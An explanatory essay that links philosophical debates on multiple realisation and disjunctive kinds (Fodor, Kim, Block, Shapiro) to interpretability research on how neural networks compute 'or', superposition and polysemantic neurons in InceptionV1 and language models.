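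As Block reports it, Fodor's reply distinguishes closed lists from open ones. The list for jade is closed because, if jadeite and nephrite are the only kinds of jade, nothing else could have been jade, however much it looked like it. The list for pain is open because a creature with a silicon brain could be in pain, even if no such creature exists. So "H or R or M" leaves out some possible pains and can't be the same property as pain.

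Block doesn't think this distinction answers Kim's argument. We can extend the list to include every realiser that the laws of nature allow. As a matter of law, pain will then occur exactly when one of the listed states does, which is all that premise 4 requires. And a long, open-ended list of unlike states seems even less projectible than a short one. Fodor's distinction shows that pain is not identical to a list of its actual realisers, but Kim's argument doesn't need that identity.

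Fodor therefore needs a reason to think that pains behave alike despite their different bases. He had already argued in 1974 that such cases are possible. Two things share many properties however much they differ physically, and some of those properties might be the ones that a special science's laws connect. A neurologist might even be able to explain why two very different brain events have the same effects on behaviour.

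Explaining why this should happen often is another matter. *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (Loewer 2019) quotes a 1997 passage in which Fodor admitted that he was perplexed by the existence of any sciences besides physics. According to Loewer, Fodor and Kim both believe that microscopic physical things make up or realise everything the special sciences study, and that the laws governing those microscopic things are complete. Unlike Kim, Fodor also believes that some special sciences have kinds and laws of their own that don't reduce to those of physics.

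Rigidity may be a counterexample to Kim, a suggestion Block credits to Hartry Field. The laws of mechanics connect rigidity with properties such as angular momentum, and they apply to both glass and ice, even though the forces that hold the parts of glass in place differ from those in ice. Rigidity would then be projectible despite having different kinds of realisers.

Block thinks Kim can answer this by distinguishing ideal rigidity from real rigidity. A body is ideally rigid if its parts always stay the same distance apart. The general laws are about this purely geometrical property, which glass and ice both have. Real rigidity depends on the forces inside a material, and any laws about when it fails will differ from one material to another. This answer is reasonable, but it accepts part of Fodor's view, that glass and ice fall under the same laws because of something they share, whatever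 forces are responsible. A psychologist might hope to find a similarly abstract property that all pains share.

### Why unlike realisers can behave alike

Block replies to Kim that the realisers of a mental property probably have something in common. The first of his two reasons is that the laws of nature limit the ways to build a system with a given ability. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think and talk in Disney films but a real thinker needs much more structure than a teacup has. Similarly, every eye needs some transparent material to let light in.

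The second reason is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design often push different systems towards the same result. Pens work in many different ways, but we can safely expect the next one we pick up not to dissolve in its own ink. Schoolchildren learn fractions through different lessons, yet many end up with much the same understanding.

Selection favours things for what they do, so selection alone gives little reason to expect them to work the same way inside. Block therefore expects more similarity in function than in physical make-up. His best example is Roger Shepard's research on generalisation. Suppose you enjoy an unfamiliar fruit and then choose another from a bowl. The less a fruit resembles the first one, the less likely you are to pick it. Shepard found that this likelihood falls roughly exponentially with distance in a space of perceived similarity. If it halves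 over a certain distance, it falls to a quarter over twice that distance.

Shepard found the same kind of curve in several sets of data, including some on how pigeons perceive colours and how people perceive Morse code. He also showed that a well-designed creature would have this curve, given some simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. So we have reason to expect the curve in other animals, even ones with very different brains.

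Other facts about perception depend on how a particular brain is arranged. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when something touches their cheek. This happens because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other, and signals from the cheek spread into the area that the hand no longer uses. We have little reason to expect the same thing in a creature whose brain has a different layout.

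Perception is therefore projectible for some purposes and not for others. Block concludes that whether a property is a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties we want to predict, so the answer will usually be "Yes and no, to various degrees."

This also weakens Kim's example of jade. People classify both minerals as jade partly because of their appearance, so a million green pieces of jadeite give us some reason to expect nephrite to be green, but they are very weak evidence about its chemistry. Kim's argument would be more convincing if it used a property unrelated to why people call both minerals jade.

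An obvious danger of Block's approach is that it is easy to invent reasons why evolution would favour a trait. Block points out that someone running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better not to think about the ankle, which weakens the explanation that pain evolved to be distracting so that animals attend to their injuries. A plausible story about why a trait is useful is weak evidence that other creatures have it. Shepard's curve is more convincing because it has data from different species as well as a theoretical explanation.

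Selection may also make realisers less alike. Rosenberg (2001) argues that selection is the source of multiple realisation across the special sciences, and expects it eventually to produce causal differences between realisers large enough to prevent general laws. Rosenberg and Block may both be right about different cases, since selection can preserve a function while the mechanisms behind it diverge. We have to study the mechanisms to find out whether they still have enough effects in common to support predictions.

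On one account, things with common effects form a kind when they share a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that some mechanism holds together. One of Molina Marchese's examples of disjunctive realisation is a person's memory of visiting the Palazzo Pitti in Florence, which may depend on different brain states on different occasions. Critics object that researchers choose which brain states to list as realising the memory, so any generalisation about the list reflects those choices and not the world.

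If the memory is a homeostatic cluster, the researchers' choices matter less. Something in the brain would have to keep the parts of the memory, such as recalling the rooms and recognising the paintings, together while the underlying states changed. We could look for that mechanism. Jade would do badly on this test because carvers and buyers grouped its two minerals together for looking and behaving alike. That explains the similarities people were looking for but gives us no reason to expect others.

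A critic might reply that if one mechanism is responsible for all the cases, they were never very different. This may be true, but it is a weak objection if the question is whether the cases belong together. Brain states joined by "or" in a list can still have a real similarity, just as emeralds listed that way can.

### Corkscrews and a checklist

Lawrence Shapiro raised a different problem in "Multiple Realizations" (2000), arguing that many supposed cases of multiple realisation are trivial. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one, for example, are both rigid enough for the job and remove a cork in exactly the same way. If the difference in metal were enough for multiple realisation, a difference in colour might be enough too, and almost everything would be multiply realised.

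A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are a more interesting case. The first has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while the second has two arms that raise the screw when someone pushes them down. Shapiro thought this sort of case also had a problem, which Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* presents as a dilemma. If two realisers have the same causal properties relevant to the job, they don't count as different realisers. If they have different ones, they belong to different kinds, so there is no single kind for them to realise. The two types of corkscrew have little in common except that they remove corks, which is true by definition.

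Weiskopf replies that things with different mechanisms can still have a lot in common, such as the eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals. Both use lateral inhibition, in which active cells dampen the activity of their neighbours, and this sharpens the edges in an image. The horseshoe crab does this with a seemingly random tangle of nerve fibres that use histamine as the chemical messenger. Mammals have neatly layered retinas with many more types of cell, and they use a different messenger, GABA, along with direct electrical connections.

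Despite these differences, both animals see Mach bands, illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The standard explanation is that lateral inhibition produces the stripes in both. If so, one generalisation covers both kinds of eye and is not part of the definition of an eye. Weiskopf acknowledges that the standard explanation may be wrong, but even then the two animals would share lateral inhibition.

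Shapiro instead takes the repeated evolution of lateral inhibition to show that there are very few ways to build a visual system. Weiskopf replies that these limits mostly concern how a system is organised and leave room for different physical mechanisms. This seems right about the crab, since one could not simply transplant its circuit into a mammal. But whether the two animals have the same mechanism depends on the level of detail. Described coarsely enough, they do, just as both corkscrews use a screw and a lever.

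In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set out four conditions for deciding such cases. In plain words, two things are a genuine case of multiple realisation if they meet all of the following:

1. **Same kind.** One way of classifying things, such as a psychologist's, puts them in the same kind.
2. **Different kinds.** Another way of classifying things, such as a neuroscientist's, puts them in different kinds.
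3. **Relevant difference.** The differences that separate them in the second classification are among the things that make them count as the same in the first. In other words, they do the same job in different ways.
4. **More than individual variation.** These differences are not simply the ones that the first classification already recognises between members of the same kind, such as one doing the job a little better than the other.

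The steel and aluminium corkscrews fail the third condition, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove a cork. Two waiter's corkscrews with levers of slightly different lengths fail the fourth. Lever length affects how a corkscrew works, but here it only makes one a little easier to use. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one plausibly meet all four conditions, provided the second classification sorts corkscrews by their lever systems. The eyes of crabs and mammals are a stronger case, because neuroscientists have independent reasons for classifying the two circuits differently.

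A well-known experiment on ferrets is a less clear case. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could apparently still see. This looks like a second way of realising vision, but Polger reports two objections from sceptics. The rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, so it is doubtful that both groups had the same ability, as the first condition requires. The rewired hearing area had also developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a normal visual area, so the two realisers may not have been different enough to meet the second condition.

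The four conditions help us decide whether two mechanisms are really different, but they don't answer Kim's objection that psychologists may have no right to treat all pains as one kind. The first condition requires a classification that puts both things in the same kind, so someone who applies the conditions still has to show that this higher-level classification supports predictions.

### One property, several, or only a concept

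Fodor, Kim and Weiskopf all expect a scientific kind to support generalisations, so they largely agree on premise 6. The main disagreement is over premises 2 and 3. Block doubts that the realisers of mental properties are as different as premise 2 requires. Fodor and Weiskopf accept that the realisers may be very different physically, but deny that this stops them from sharing the properties that matter to a special science. These disagreements leave three possible verdicts on a multiply realised kind.

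A multiply realised property may still be one property. The evidence would be that what we learn from one realiser keeps proving true of the others, including facts outside the kind's definition. Lateral inhibition is a good candidate if it does explain Mach bands in both crabs and mammals. Someone who holds this view can accept that a list of the physical mechanisms contains an "or".

A multiply realised property may instead be several properties. Predictions then succeed within each group of realisers but fail across groups. Jadeite and nephrite differ chemically, so a chemist does better to study them separately. Kim thinks human pain and reptile pain are probably like this.

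Finally, pain may be a useful concept that doesn't pick out a single property. Kim compares it with the concept of a table. There are plenty of tables, and the word is useful, but there are no scientific laws about tables as such. Block discusses a similar case, the property of causing sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both have this property, but they are chemically different and work in different ways. If we found that one caused cancer, we would have only a slight reason to suspect the other.

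The last two verdicts can both be true of the same kind. Kim, for example, holds that human pain and reptile pain are real properties and that "pain" in general expresses only a concept. But one verdict can also be true without the other, because a general concept doesn't always divide into a few scientific kinds. A mineralogist can replace "jade" with two more precise terms, but nobody has a short list of scientific kinds to replace "table".

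Kim also says that anyone who accepts disjunctive properties can identify pain with the single property of being in H, R or M. This would be one property in name, but no more projectible than "arthritis or lupus", so identifying pain with it should not count as the first verdict.

If Block is right that kinds are relative, whether something counts as one property or several can also depend on the question being asked. Perception might be one property for a psychologist who wants to predict how animals generalise from one fruit to the next, and several for a doctor who wants to know what a patient will feel after losing a hand.

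## How does a network compute an "or", and how does that differ from superposition?

Interpretability researchers can inspect every weight in a network and calculate what happens to each alternative, whereas philosophers who disagree about pain have to guess what its realisers have in common. The researchers' calculations show that a neuron can respond to both dogs and cars either because the network is computing "dog or car" or because it is using that neuron to help represent two separate features.

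### Adding is almost the same as "or"

Suppose that a is 1 when an image contains a dog and 0 when it doesn't, and that b does the same for cars. A neuron that adds them and applies a ReLU has the activation ReLU(a + b). Like the "cat+car" sum, this is 2 instead of 1 when both are present. A second neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), is active only when both are present, so it computes "and". Subtracting the second from the first gives a true "or":

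| Image contains | a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the second neuron's output twice gives 0, 1, 1, 0. This is the exclusive "or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two is present.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that single idealised neurons could compute "not", "and" and "or", while XOR needed a small network, as *Illustrating a neural model of logic computations* (2012) recounts. Their neurons either fired or didn't, so for an "or" neuron, an input sum of 2 had the same effect as a sum of 1. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so the "or" above needs a correction.

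A network can also get a true "or" from one ReLU neuron. ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when the image contains neither a dog nor a car, and 0 otherwise. If the next layer subtracts this from 1, the result is "dog or car". Someone who looked only at the images that make the neuron fire would see trees, teapots and faces, and could easily miss that the network uses it to compute "dog or car".

Real activations come in degrees, so the logic is less exact. If a and b are both 0.5, perhaps because the image contains a vague hint of each, then ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1, the same as for an image that definitely contains a dog.

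### What a probe can detect

Researchers often look for a property with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and compares it with a threshold. Suppose "dog" and "car" have separate directions at right angles. A probe can add the values along the two directions, and a threshold of 0.5 then separates images with a dog or a car from images with neither.

The probe succeeds even if no part of the network combines dogs with cars, because the probe does the combining. It could do the same for any other group of features, and a layer with 100 separate features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Overlapping directions would add noise, but the probe would still work when the interference was small. So a successful probe for "dog or car" shows that the information is available, but gives almost no evidence that the network treats the disjunction as a feature.

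Unlike OR, XOR cannot be computed by applying a single threshold to a weighted sum of a and b, because no such threshold separates "dog only" and "car only" from "both" and "neither". If a linear probe reliably detected XOR on all four kinds of image, the layer would have to contain more than the two separate directions.

### Two networks with the same neuron

Much depends on what happens after a neuron fires. For example, an alarm network might have a single output that should turn on when an image contains a dog or a car, while a sorting network has one output for dogs and another for cars. If both contain a neuron n1 = dog + car with the same incoming weights, n1 has the same activation in both for every image.

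In the alarm network, later layers receive only n1. A dog alone and a car alone both give 1, so the output of those layers can't depend on which one was in the image. An image with both gives 2. If the alarm comes on whenever n1 is above 0.5, it comes on in all three cases, so the sum works as an "or".

In the sorting network, later layers also receive a second neuron, n2 = dog. They can recover "car" by subtraction:

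| Image contains | n1 | n2 | n1 − n2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The dog output copies n2, and the car output uses n1 − n2. Here n1 is only a step towards computing "dog" and "car" separately. The n1 neurons in the alarm and sorting networks respond identically, but only the alarm network uses the disjunction.

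This limits what we can learn by studying a neuron's inputs. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Most concern the images that make the neurons fire or the weights that lead into them, and this evidence would be the same for n1 in both networks. The exception is the argument from use, which is that later neurons that would naturally build on curves, such as circle and spiral detectors, use the curve detectors' output as expected.

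Even an experiment on n1 can miss the difference. Researchers often copy a neuron's activation from one image into the network's processing of another, but n1 is 1 for both a dog and a car, so copying it between those images changes nothing in either network. A better experiment on the sorting network leaves n1 at 1 and changes n2 from 1 to 0, which switches the answer from "dog" to "car". Causal abstraction is a formal framework for relating such interventions to explanations.

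A single network could also have all three outputs. The alarm would depend only on n1, while the dog and car outputs would depend on n2 as well. "Dog or car" would then be a feature for the part of the network that controls the alarm but not for the rest. So a network can use a disjunction even if some other neuron distinguishes the disjuncts. To tell whether it does, we have to check whether the later neurons we are interested in use that difference.

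### How superposition differs from "or"

A neuron in the sorting network responds to two unrelated things, but this isn't superposition, because the network has as many neurons as features.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that compressed a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list. One set of networks had 20 features and only five numbers to store them in. When every feature was usually present, the networks stored the five most important ones and dropped the rest. When most features were usually absent, they stored more than five. The extra features first appeared in pairs with exactly opposite directions.

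For example, a network can store such a pair of features, x and y, in the single number h = x − y. It then reconstructs x as ReLU(h) and y as ReLU(−h). If only x is present, h is 1 and the reconstruction is (1, 0). If only y is present, h is −1 and the reconstruction is (0, 1). If both are present, they cancel, so h is 0 and the network wrongly reconstructs (0, 0).

The error matters little if both features are rare. If each is independently present in 5% of inputs, both are present in 0.25%, or one input in 400. The network stores two features in the space of one and makes a mistake on few inputs.

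The alarm network uses an "or" to discard the difference between dogs and cars, because its task doesn't require telling them apart. Superposition has the opposite purpose. It lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions while keeping them distinguishable, and any confusion between them is an unwanted side effect. A neuron in superposition may respond to both dogs and cars, but the pattern of activity across the network usually still shows which is present.

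### Are dogs and cars the same thing to the network?

Interpretability researchers have argued online about a network that uses one feature for both dog heads and car fronts because the two never appear together in its training data. One suggested that, to such a network, the two are the same thing. Training did not require the network to separate them, and it would fail on more varied images where they appear together.

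Another researcher replied that the network might still be able to tell them apart. Even a single number can carry two features if different ranges of the number stand for different things. For example, let z be 0 for neither, 1 for a dog head and 3 for a car front. A later layer can then compute:

car = ReLU(z − 2)  
dog = z − 3 × ReLU(z − 2)

For a dog head, these give car = 0 and dog = 1, and for a car front, car = 1 and dog = 0. The method fails if both are present, because z rises to 4 and the results are car = 2 and dog = −2, but the two never appear together in training. A network that uses z in this way distinguishes dog heads from car fronts, even though both make the same neuron fire.

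The first researcher accepted this and proposed instead that such a network has a concept that humans can't describe briefly, something like "dog head or car front" together with a rule for which values mean a dog head and which mean a car front.

The original suggestion describes the alarm network well, because its later layers treat a dog and a car identically. We could also say that this network has a concept we lack a word for. But the revised description seems too generous to the network that uses z, because every neuron's responses have some accurate description, however long. If later layers immediately separate z into "dog" and "car", it is more informative to say that z carries two features.

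The researchers knew of no practical network that stored features in separate ranges of one number, as z does. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) has since shown that language models can at least respond to a direction in a similar way. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding it at four different sizes steered the model towards four different tasks. So the size of an activation can change what later layers do with it, not only how strongly they do it. But Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result doesn't show that models normally treat directions this way.

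### Joining left-facing and right-facing dogs

The dog-head neurons in InceptionV1 are an early example of an "or" in a trained network, and they favour the view that a disjunction can be a single feature. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Finally, some neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues, who traced this circuit, call the pattern "unioning over cases".

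They also note that the circuit behaves somewhat like XOR, and a simplified version shows why. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, the two activations are ReLU(l − r) and ReLU(r − l). Their sum is 1 when only one kind of evidence is present, but 0 when both are equally strong. A single head can't face both ways, so equally strong evidence for both should be rare. For nearly all real images, the sum, the "or" and the XOR agree.

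The network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then joins the two cases. It could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The neurons that join the cases take input from a slightly different position for each direction, so that the snouts end up at the same point. This suggests that the circuit matches the two cases part by part. There is no obvious equivalent for a dog's head and the front of a car.

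The circuit mostly shows how the network builds the combined neuron, and the two networks containing n1 show why we also need to know how later layers use it. The network's task gives some evidence about that. InceptionV1 has to tell apart more than a hundred kinds of dog, and none of its labels depends on which way the dog is facing, so there is good reason for it to treat the two directions alike. But other neurons respond to heads facing only one way, and later layers might still use that information. Changing the direction of the head while keeping the combined neuron's activation fixed would help settle whether they do.

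### Searching for formulas that fit neurons

Tracing circuits by hand is slow. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) made an early attempt to find disjunctions automatically. They studied 512 neurons near the end of a network trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they marked the parts of images that produced its top 0.5% of activations. They then searched for a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that picked out the same parts.

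The formulas used 1,105 concepts that people had already labelled in the images. To score a formula, Mu and Andreas took the area that both the neuron and the formula marked, and divided it by the area that at least one of them marked. If each marks 100 pixels and they share 20, the score is 20/180, or about 0.11. Mu and Andreas had too many possible formulas to try them all, so they kept the ten best at each length and extended those.

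The average score was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with up to ten, a rise of 68%. Some improvement was expected, because longer formulas give the search more ways to fit a neuron. The score of 0.099 is still low, so the formulas leave most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. But some of the longer formulas were clearly better descriptions. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", while the longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields.

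Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 40 responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into three groups:

| Kind of neuron | Number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The concepts have related meanings | 50 | Several kinds of tower |
| The concepts look alike but their names are unrelated | 28 | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| One concept with some cases excluded | 10 | "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

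The second group is the most useful for thinking about disjunctions. Cradles, buses and fire escapes have little to do with one another, but all have vertical rails, which the neuron apparently detects. The search described the neuron with an "or" because its list of labels didn't include vertical rails, not because the network computes a disjunction.

In a second network, which classified whether one sentence contradicts another, Mu and Andreas found neurons that grouped words by what they predicted. One responded when the second sentence mentioned eating, sitting or sleeping, and its output weights favoured the answer "contradiction". Such verbs often appeared in contradictory pairs in the training data. These activities don't look alike, but grouping them helped the network predict the answer, much as grouping coins with banknotes is useful to an economist. However, the rule would fail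 on sentences from other sources.

Later methods have improved the search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method that always finds the best-scoring formula, but acknowledges that formulas capture superposition only partially. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a model, rather than people, labels the images, so researchers can add a missing concept such as "vertical rails" and search again. Both methods still choose a formula by how well it fits the images that activate a neuron, so they would give n1 the same formula in the alarm network and the sorting network.

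### Reading a formula from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, started from the weights instead. They trained small networks on logical formulas, so they knew in advance what each network was supposed to compute. One network had 16 inputs, a layer of 16 neurons and a single output. Its formula joined eight pairs of inputs:

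(x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR (x2 AND x6) OR ...

Each input appeared in exactly one pair, and the output had to be true whenever both members of any pair were true.

Adler and colleagues explain the network using what they call feature channel coding. Each AND has a code, a set of neurons that receive positive weights from both of its inputs. For example, the code for "x3 AND x11" is neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each neuron in a code computes something like ReLU(x + y − b), where training sets b so that one input alone has little effect. The output neuron then adds up the results, which gives an approximate "or".

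The codes overlap, and neuron 4 belongs to four of them. If its weights on all eight inputs are similar, it detects something closer to "at least two of these eight" than to "(x3 AND x11) OR (x0 AND x4) OR (x7 AND x15) OR (x1 AND x14)". It responds about as strongly to x3 and x4 together, which aren't a pair in that formula, as it does to the pairs that are. Eight inputs make 28 pairs, and only four of them are in the formula.

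The network can still get the right answer because it uses the other neurons too. The inputs x3 and x11 share a code of six neurons, while the codes for x3 and x4 share only neurons 0 and 4, so the wrong pair (x3 and x4) produces a much weaker signal. Neuron 3 responds strongly to the wrong pair, and its negative output weight cancels much of that signal.

The output neuron in this small network computes a genuine "or" of all eight ANDs, because that is its task. The four-part "or" for neuron 4 is misleading. It fairly summarizes the correct pairs that activate the neuron, but no part of the network has to compute that disjunction.

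Adler and colleagues could also recover the formula without running the network. They ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and looked for inputs whose weights had the most similar patterns across the neurons. If the weights for x3 were most like those for x11, they concluded that the formula paired x3 with x11. They tested this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. When there was enough data for the network to learn the task well, the method almost always recovered the entire formula.

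This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the inputs, because it identifies the computation. But these networks were small, mostly with a single layer between input and output, and the researchers knew what kind of formula to look for. A language model has many more layers, and there is no known formula to check the results against.

The network also had twice as many neurons as ANDs, enough for each AND to have its own, but training still produced overlapping codes. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why neuron 4 is polysemantic. Adler and colleagues suspect that training is more likely to find an overlapping arrangement because there are many more of them than separate ones.

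### Do the neurons of language models hold superposition at all?

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared set of activations called the residual stream. Some layers, called MLPs, read from the stream, apply a nonlinear function in a large set of neurons and add the result back to the stream.

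Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained models that are at or near full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
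- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the errors that superposition causes would probably cost more than it saved.
- VPD, a method for splitting a language model's weights into components, found fewer active MLP components than there are MLP neurons.

The first reason draws on Linsefors's toy models, and other toy models give it mixed support. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network could compute absolute values in superposition. But when Adler and colleagues trained networks on formulas with four-input ANDs, errors began to build up once the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The fourth reason is more direct because it concerns a language model, though it depends on whether VPD finds all the components that matter.

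Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, but a fact doesn't need its own neuron if a combination of neurons can produce it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a model can spread a fact over many neurons without each neuron representing unrelated features.

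Others have reached similar conclusions about neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that researchers can describe MLP neurons concisely and predict when they fire. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to this view, measured how many MLP neurons a model needs for each token, or piece of text, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This doesn't contradict Linsefors, because many neurons can be active at once without any of them holding several features. But it means that explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron may take more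 work in a larger model, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

If Linsefors is right, we can't assume that an "or" in an MLP neuron's description results from a shortage of space. The neuron might compute a disjunction that later layers use, as in the alarm network, or be one part of a calculation that keeps the cases separate, as in the sorting network. It might also detect something the researcher had no label for, such as vertical rails.

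## Do neurons that respond to unrelated inputs have one job?

The neuron that fired for cradles, buses and fire escapes seemed disjunctive only because nobody had labelled vertical rails. Researchers may have similarly overlooked a feature shared by the inputs that activate InceptionV1's cat and car neuron, the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron.

One way to check is to guess what cats and cars have in common, then test the guess on other things. The introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example that if the neuron detects sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the article, researchers who ran experiments like this on similar neurons found that only cats and cars activated them.

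This kind of experiment can rule out sleekness, but cats and cars might share some other property that nobody has thought to test. Feature visualisation seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't start from a guess. For this neuron, it produced pictures of whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

### A detector of V shapes

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that those pictures were misleading and that the neuron detects V shapes. The journalist 高 (2026) summarises the reasoning in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. A program that only raises a neuron's activation will take shortcuts. InceptionV1 learned from photographs that included many cats and dogs, so the program tends to add whiskers and fur to its images even when the neuron detects something else.

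Cammarata's team changed the program so that it had to produce images that activate the network much as real photographs do. They also looked for the things that push the neuron's total furthest below zero. The neuron responded to the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels lowered its total.

The flames and the fireboat are the most convincing part of this evidence because a V shape predicts responses to them even though they are neither cats nor cars. Finding something that only cats and cars share would be less convincing, since any two things have something in common. The V shape also passes the test of resemblance, because a fox's face resembles a flame in outline but not a ball. If the list is right, the earlier claim that only cats and cars activate such neurons is wrong for this neuron.

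It isn't obvious how detecting V shapes would explain the neuron's response to cat legs. The round shapes also matter less than they seem to, because InceptionV1's ReLU turns every negative total into zero. A ball and a blank wall may give the neuron very different totals, but the next layer receives 0 for both. Even if the neuron detects V shapes, we would still need to know whether later layers use it that way.

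### The car feature among the dog neurons

Cammarata also rejects the standard interpretation of the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature spreads into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. A later neuron would have to combine the dog neurons in the right proportions to do this, but according to Cammarata, "nothing reads that combination".

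Cammarata's team concluded that the dog neurons detect whether something is symmetrical and directly facing the camera. As 高 describes it, the team followed the signal forwards, calculating how small changes in these neurons would affect later ones and switching off parts of the circuit to see what changed. Feature visualisation produced dogs because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars. After these neurons detect that a car is facing forwards, the signal continues into both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

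If this is right, the later neurons represent that something faces the camera, not that it is a car, so the circuit is not a case of disjunctive realisation. We also don't need an "or" to describe what these neurons respond to, because dogs and cars can both face a camera.

This argument is stronger than the one about V shapes because it includes what later neurons do. However, it relies on a failure to find something, so it is only as strong as the search. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In*, and that nobody seems to have published another.

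Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons, by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Cammarata reports that all ten neurons were easy to interpret and responded to a broader range of inputs, whereas superposition would lead us to expect each one to mix unrelated features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

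So the network joined related cases, as it does with left-facing and right-facing dog heads. This result is easy to get in an early layer, which deals mostly with lines and simple shapes and may have few unrelated things to combine. Better evidence comes from Cammarata, who trained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes that varied by a factor of 300. In the smaller networks, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

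### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

Language models are a harder case, and Cammarata's team made a preliminary audit of one, Qwen3-32B. In many recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a function that keeps negative values close to zero, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The first sum acts as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers describe these two "poles" separately.

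The team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. It did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models, tools and standards, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the increase.

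Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what one views as "one thing". For example, a researcher could count similar idioms in two languages as one job or as two. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected with him. A Titanic neuron fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Cammarata thinks the exact number is unimportant and that the reason things share a neuron matters much more. But because the figure depends on the definition of "one thing", we can't use it to choose that definition.

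The auditing tool also listed some cases for the Titanic neuron that seemed to have nothing to do with the ship. On closer inspection, the neuron was often firing because the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says that a closer look almost always reveals a connection like this. That may be true, but if researchers re-examine only the cases that seem unrelated, the number of unrelated cases can only fall. A fairer audit would decide in advance what counts as a connection.

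Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes the result look cleaner. Suppose a neuron represents the Titanic when it is positive and broccoli when it is negative. Each pole has one job, so both pass. But the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored unrelated features this way, as pairs with opposite directions, so a high score for poles doesn't rule out that form of superposition.

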